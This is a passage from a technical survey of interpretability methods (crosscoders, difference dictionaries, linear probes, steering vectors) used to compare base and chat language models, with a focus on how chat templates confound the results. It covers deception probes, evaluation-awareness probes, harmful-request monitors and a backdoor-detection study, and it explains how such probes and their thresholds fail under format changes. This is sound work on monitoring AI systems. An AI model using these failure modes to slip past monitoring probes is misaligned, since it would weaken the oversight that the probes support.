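Another result from that crosscoder counts against the simplest form of reuse. None of its chat-only features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a feature that was shared or belonged more to the base model (a norm difference below 0.6). In the apology example, the chat-only feature and the shared one would have a similarity of 1. So the 134 features are not close copies of base features the crosscoder learned. They could still be altered versions, since rotating a direction by 30 degrees lowers its similarity to the original to 0.87. They could also combine several base features, or match a base feature too rare for the dictionary to include.

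Each side's main tool is also biased toward that side's conclusion. Galichin and colleagues used dictionaries trained only on base models, which have no entries for features that tuning created, so anything new in the chat model appears as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old features. A crosscoder can learn a separate entry for a new feature, but it may also learn one for an old feature that appears in a new context.

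The two views can also both be right. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 62,373 features, or 85 per cent, were clearly shared, so reused features could account for most of what tuning changed. About a hundred new features, many of them on template tokens, would hardly affect the average error that Galichin and colleagues measured.

To test a single feature, a researcher could take its direction in the chat model and search a wide range of text for passages that strongly activate that direction in the base model. If the passages had a related meaning, such as letters of apology for a refusal feature, the researcher could then add the direction to the base model's activations as it continues ordinary text. If the base model began to apologize, the direction could already produce that behavior before chat tuning, and the feature would count as reused. If neither step worked, even with roughly similar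 directions, the case for a new feature would be much stronger.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

Other methods look only at what changed. An SAE can learn from the difference between the two models' activations on the same token:

$$\Delta x = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}$$

A feature with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out, so a difference SAE doesn't need a dictionary entry for it. In 2025, two groups trained difference SAEs on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. One group, which included several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's developers, tested both methods in the hybrid model. The difference SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. Its chat-specific features alone closed 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for the crosscoder's. A version with 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent,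 so the advantage didn't come from having more features.

The other group found a feature that seems to suppress a phrase. In 42 per cent of 1,000 runs, the hybrid model ended a greeting by offering to help with any questions "or concerns". Adding the feature's direction reduced this to 2 per cent. An apparent addition in the chat model's activations may therefore work by preventing something the base model would have written.

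Difference SAEs are good at finding changes that affect behaviour, but worse than crosscoders for deciding whether a feature is new. If an apology direction has strength 5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the difference is 5 units along that direction, whether or not the base model uses that direction in other contexts. The method also subtracts the base model's activations on unfamiliar delimiters, so some features on template tokens may reflect those activations instead of anything the chat model computes.

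Results from different crosscoders aren't always comparable either. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a difference SAE with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. The crosscoder's penalty applies only to the feature strengths and leaves out the separate lengths of the two directions, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues identify as the reason features become exclusive to one model.

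Two designs from 2026 reserve space for features that differ between models, so that new features don't have to compete with shared ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features specific to each model. The paper compares a Qwen model with a Llama model and finds a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism.

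*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves some features that the models don't share, and uses them to represent the difference between the models' activations. The paper tested this design on ten models that narrow fine-tuning had changed in known ways. A test counted as a success if a feature matched the change and steering confirmed the feature's effect. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier fix from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which sets aside some features as shared and penalizes them less, succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five with 200 active features and on four with 400.

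The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma may therefore have missed some of what chat tuning added. But a design that reserves places for exclusive features will tend to fill them even if tuning created nothing new, and there is no list of known changes from chat tuning to check the results against. A control could train the same crosscoder on a base model and a copy given a little more pretraining on plain text. The number of exclusive features it found there would show how many to expect without chat tuning.

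## Which conclusions fail when the template does not match?

When the template does not match, a dictionary still returns feature strengths and a probe still returns a score, so researchers can draw wrong conclusions from numbers that look normal. Four common claims may be wrong as a result: that a feature has a certain meaning, that a dictionary is faithful to the model, that tuning changed a feature, and that a probe or steering direction will work in deployment.

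### Does a feature respond to the meaning or the format?

A feature's label can be wrong when every example of the concept has the same format. If a researcher looks for a "harmful request" feature by comparing templated harmful requests with plain web text, a feature that fires on any reply cue will look just as good as one that detects harmful requests.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested a probe meant to distinguish evaluations of a model from ordinary use. Evaluations often have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in such layouts, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so layout, rather than style, caused the errors. The researchers then trained a new probe on data in which layout did not predict whether a prompt was an evaluation.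 It misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the reformatted prompts and recognized all the evaluations that had a casual format.

The same control works for features. The researcher measures the feature on harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the chat template. A feature for harm should fire on both harmful groups, and a feature for the format should fire on both templated groups. If the feature fires only on templated harmful requests, it may be one of those that hold information about the request at template tokens. This test shows only when the feature fires, so a claim about its effects also needs an intervention.

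System prompts can mislead researchers in the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked chat models factual questions under two kinds of system prompt. One made the model a helpful assistant, and the other made it one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. All the true answers came from the assistant and all the false ones from the characters, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

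| What the probe learned from | Different system prompts | Same system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The last two probes hardly changed. In their training data, the system prompt didn't reveal which replies were true.

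However, this test changes more than the system prompt. After a character prompt, the false answer is also more likely than the true one, and it follows the instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. The probe may therefore partly detect whether an answer fits its instructions.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that system prompts strongly affect how well deception probes perform. Across 2,000 probes, most of the variation in performance came from the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training. The choice of tokens had little effect, even though one option used only template tokens.

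### When a good average hides the template tokens

A dictionary can have a low FVU and still fail at the template tokens. In an invented example, a conversation has 200 token positions whose activations all vary by the same amount. Ten are template tokens with an FVU of 0.60, and the other 190 have an FVU of 0.10. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.60 + 190 \times 0.10}{200} = 0.125$$

Average error can hide a dictionary's failure on template tokens. Suppose a dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.60 on template tokens and 0.10 elsewhere. If template tokens make up 5% of positions, its average FVU is 0.125, only 0.025 higher than if it worked equally well everywhere. A second dictionary with an FVU of 0.12 at every position would have almost the same average, but its error on template tokens would be a fifth as large. Longer messages would hide the failure even better.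 With ten template tokens among 1,000 positions, the first dictionary's average would be 0.105.

Such failures usually come from the dictionary's training text, as with the web-text dictionaries in *Breaking the Block*, and a separate FVU for each template position would reveal them. But even that number can be misleading, because the usual formula measures variation from the mean of all tokens. The final newline is the same token in every prompt, so much of its distance from that mean may be a constant. Suppose that the constant part has a squared length of 9 and the part that depends on the request has an average squared length of 1. A dictionary that reproduces only the constant part has an FVU of 1 / 10, or 0.10, although it has lost everything about the request. The solution is to use the mean $\bar{x}_p$ for that position $p$, taken over many prompts $n$:

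$$\mathrm{FVU}_p = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_{n,p} - \hat{x}_{n,p} \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_{n,p} - \bar{x}_p \rVert^2}$$

In the example, this gives an FVU of 1, which correctly shows that the dictionary is useless for comparing requests at that position.

Researchers can also test the effect on behaviour by replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions only at the template positions. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the dictionary fails to capture something important for refusal, even if its average FVU is low.

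### The refusal case study

Galichin and colleagues used refusal to argue that tuning changes when existing features fire. They studied layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary trained on the base model. They targeted the chat model's refusal direction, which they measured at the last newline of the template.

They ran the dictionary on both models and calculated how much more strongly each feature fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. For each model, they then took the features with the largest differences and looked for the non-negative combination of their directions that was closest to the refusal direction. The table shows the cosine similarity between that combination and the refusal direction.

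| Number of features | Chosen on the base model | Chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the features reproduce. It is 26 per cent for the 64 features chosen on the chat model and 12 per cent for those chosen on the base model. Only 5 of the 64 features were on both lists.

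The features chosen on the chat model also affected its behaviour much more than those chosen on the base model. When the researchers removed the combined direction of the chat-model features from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the base-model features. When they added the direction instead, the model refused about half of 100 harmless requests with the chat-model features and less than 5 per cent with the base-model features.

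These interventions are good evidence that a base dictionary contains directions that can control refusal in the chat model. But they can't show that tuning made the two lists different, because the format changed too. The chat model received its template, and Galichin and colleagues measured it at the newline just before the reply. The base model received only the request and a newline, after which it might write an answer or another request.

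The two lists could have differed considerably even if the researchers had used the chat model for both and changed only the format, since Zhao and colleagues found different groupings at different positions within the same chat models.

The test also favours the features chosen on the chat model, because the target direction comes from the same model and position. A base model might represent harmful requests clearly along some other direction and still score badly. The overlap of 5 features is a crude measure, because a feature that ranks 65th in the base model counts as missing even if it responds strongly to harm.

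### Changing the model and the format separately

To separate the two effects, researchers need to test both models in both formats.

| | Plain format | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Chat model | C | D |

Galichin and colleagues compared A with D. For any quantity measured in all four conditions, such as a feature's average strength, this difference has two parts:

$$D - A = (C - A) + (D - C)$$

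The first part is the effect of tuning in plain format, and the second is the effect of the template on the chat model. Condition B shows whether the template has a similar effect on the base model. If it does, $D - C$ and $B - A$ will be about equal. If they differ, tuning changed how the model responds to the template.

*As a Language Model* measured three of the four conditions in eight pairs of models. It counted two kinds of reply to questions about the models themselves: disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model", and claims of experience, such as "I feel".

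| | A: base, plain | C: chat, plain | D: chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

For disclaimers, A and D differ by 41 percentage points, of which 24 come from tuning and 17 from the template. For claims of experience, tuning raised the rate by 9.5 points in plain format, and the template then lowered it by 14. Comparing A with D shows only the net drop of 4.5 points, which wrongly suggests that tuning made these claims rarer.

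The activations showed a similar split. In a middle layer, the chat model's mean activation without the template was, on average, 38 per cent of the way from the base model's mean to the chat model's mean with the template. This is weaker evidence because the wording of the replies also differed between conditions.

Conditions B and C each give one model an unfamiliar format. B is harder to measure because some base models produce gibberish when given the template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suggests giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching question-and-answer format, but does not test this.

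In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied where models store facts. Each prompt contained four worked examples, two true statements and two false, followed by a new statement to judge. They patched activations at each token and layer to see which ones changed the answer. The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The method compares the same tokens in both models, so the similarity can't be due to each model having its own format.

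For refusal, researchers could list the top 64 features at the newline in each of the four conditions and compare the other lists with D's. If C's list were similar to D's and B's were not, tuning would be the main cause of the change. If B's were similar and C's were not, the main cause would be the format. If neither were similar, the features would probably depend on a tuned model receiving its own template. The researchers should also compare two lists for D made from different sets of requests. If those shared only 30 features, for example, even two perfectly matched conditions would share only about 30.

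### How much do dictionaries differ without tuning?

Some researchers train one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, then look for features that appear in only one dictionary. But two dictionaries can differ even when the model, text and format are the same.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's initial weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

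Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42 per cent. A researcher who compared two such Llama dictionaries and attributed every unmatched feature to tuning would therefore find about 92,000 "new" features even though no tuning had taken place.

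Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One feature in the Pythia dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Ease of interpretation is therefore not evidence that a feature is new.

Larger dictionaries and those with more active features per token shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. TopK dictionaries were less consistent than those trained with an L1 penalty. The figures above come from dictionaries for the outputs of feed-forward networks and may differ for the residual stream.

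The control is to train at least two dictionaries with different seeds for each model. If, hypothetically, 30 per cent of features matched between two base dictionaries and 28 per cent matched between a base and a chat dictionary, tuning could explain very little of the mismatch between base and chat. If only 10 per cent matched between base and chat, tuning could explain much more.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that every dictionary in that collection started from the same seed. A match between two of them may therefore partly reflect their shared starting weights.

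Galichin and colleagues ran a single dictionary on both models, which avoids the matching problem. But a dictionary trained with another seed might give a different set of refusal features, so repeating the case study with several dictionaries would show which features recur.

### Probes and steering directions in a new format

Researchers have tested probes and steering directions in new formats, with very mixed results. Some of these tests change only the wording around a statement, not the chat template.

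Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They then asked the model whether the same statements were correct. For simple facts, the directions from the two formats were almost at right angles, and the probes' performance dropped sharply at some layers. The drop was smaller for arithmetic. The formats ended in different tokens (a full stop and a colon), but the results were similar when both ended with a full stop. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so asking for a judgement seems to matter more than the exact words.

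*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found much smaller losses for function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector with a different prompt wording usually reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The largest loss was in English-to-Spanish translation, where accuracy fell from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent, while the opposites task showed no loss. Vectors that worked poorly in their own format also tended to work poorly in others, which suggests that the quality of the vector mattered more than the change of format.

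Von Klinski and colleagues trained truth probes on simple facts, with and without the chat template, and tested them on the models' true and false answers in chats. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training format | Token measured | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.840 | 0.625 |
| Plain | End-of-turn token | 0.900 | | |
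| Template | End-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.735 | 0.672 |

Matching the template does not guarantee a better probe. In Llama, the probe trained on plain statements was not much better than chance. Moving the measurement to the end-of-turn token fixed this even without the rest of the chat format, and adding the rest made no further difference. In Gemma 3, the probe trained with the template did worse than the plain one. In Gemma 4 it did slightly better, but when both answers followed the same character prompt, its score fell to 0.215, compared with 0.626 for the plain probe.

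*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on gpt-oss-20b with three chat templates. The peak AUROC was substantially higher with the default template. The paper concludes that the other templates reduce the model's apparent awareness of being tested. Those templates might instead have changed how the model represents this information, making the probe less effective.

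*As a Language Model* found a disclaimer direction in templated conversations and added it to three chat models with and without the template. On average, steering was no less effective without the template.

| Model | Disclaimers with template | After steering | Disclaimers without template | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 33% | 53% |
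| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 52% | 75% |

The average increase was 21 percentage points with the template and 22 without it. However, a random direction of the same size lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, so many directions may strongly affect this model. The results for Llama and Gemma are more convincing because random directions had little effect on those models.

### From the base model to the chat model

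Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after chat tuning. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 requests in which harmless questions contained alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" This made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognizing keywords. The table shows the AUROC for each base model's probe and for a new probe trained on the chat model. The last column gives the angle between the two models' directions from safe to unsafe requests.

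| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | New probe on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the base probes to the chat model caused almost no drop in score, and three of the four scores rose. New probes scored 0.010 to 0.027 higher than the reused ones, and this gap is the real loss from reusing them. On a separate set of requests, all four base probes did slightly better on the chat model than on the base model.

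A rotation of 34 degrees sounds large, but it should have only a small effect on this kind of score. If the activations for safe and unsafe requests form two equal round clouds, and the rotation is the only source of loss, the new score is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{reused}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \times \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this predicts a fall from 0.899 to about 0.86, and the measured score was 0.872. A change in a direction's angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will fail.

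Tsatsos ran all the models on plain requests, which compares condition A with condition C. This isolates the effect of tuning well but doesn't test condition D, the condition that matters for monitoring a chat model in use. The probes also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request, where Zhao and colleagues would expect the activations to represent harmfulness more than refusal.

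That distinction may explain why Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They found that truthfulness directions were very similar before and after tuning and worked in both models. The refusal directions differed. The one from the base model had only a limited effect on the chat model, though the one from the chat model did work on the base model. If tuning teaches a model to connect harmful requests to refusals, a probe for harm could still work after tuning while a steering direction for refusal does not.

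Steering vectors for reasoning also lost much of their effect when moved from chat models to base models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improved performance on mathematics. On three base models, vectors from the chat versions gave 28 to 38 per cent of the improvement that each base model got from its own vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, where the figure was 28 per cent, the researchers used the same template for both models, so a difference in format can't explain the loss.

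An exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final chat model. Steering the chat model with directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, and directions from any stage of chat tuning worked much better. The directions also changed noticeably between the base model and the first stage of chat tuning. If the tuned checkpoints received a template and the earlier ones did not, the format could explain part of that change.

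Their results also show why a high AUROC isn't enough to prove that a probe has transferred. On ordinary test data, the score was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test requests to avoid vocabulary from the training data lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. A probe that depends on keywords can work on every checkpoint without a shared representation of harm. Tsatsos controlled for this with a text-only classifier, which scored 0.728, well below the probes. On the separate set of requests, however, the advantage of the base models' probes shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

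A probe's threshold can also stop working while its AUROC stays good. Suppose that a probe gives harmful requests an average score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and flags anything above 0. If the template adds 3 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the average harmless request now scores 1 and most harmless requests trigger a false alarm. Tsatsos found that a threshold catching 90 per cent of unsafe requests in one dataset caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic ones in another. Anyone using a probe on a chat model therefore needs to set the threshold and measure false alarms on templated conversations, including the default system prompt if the model will be used with one.
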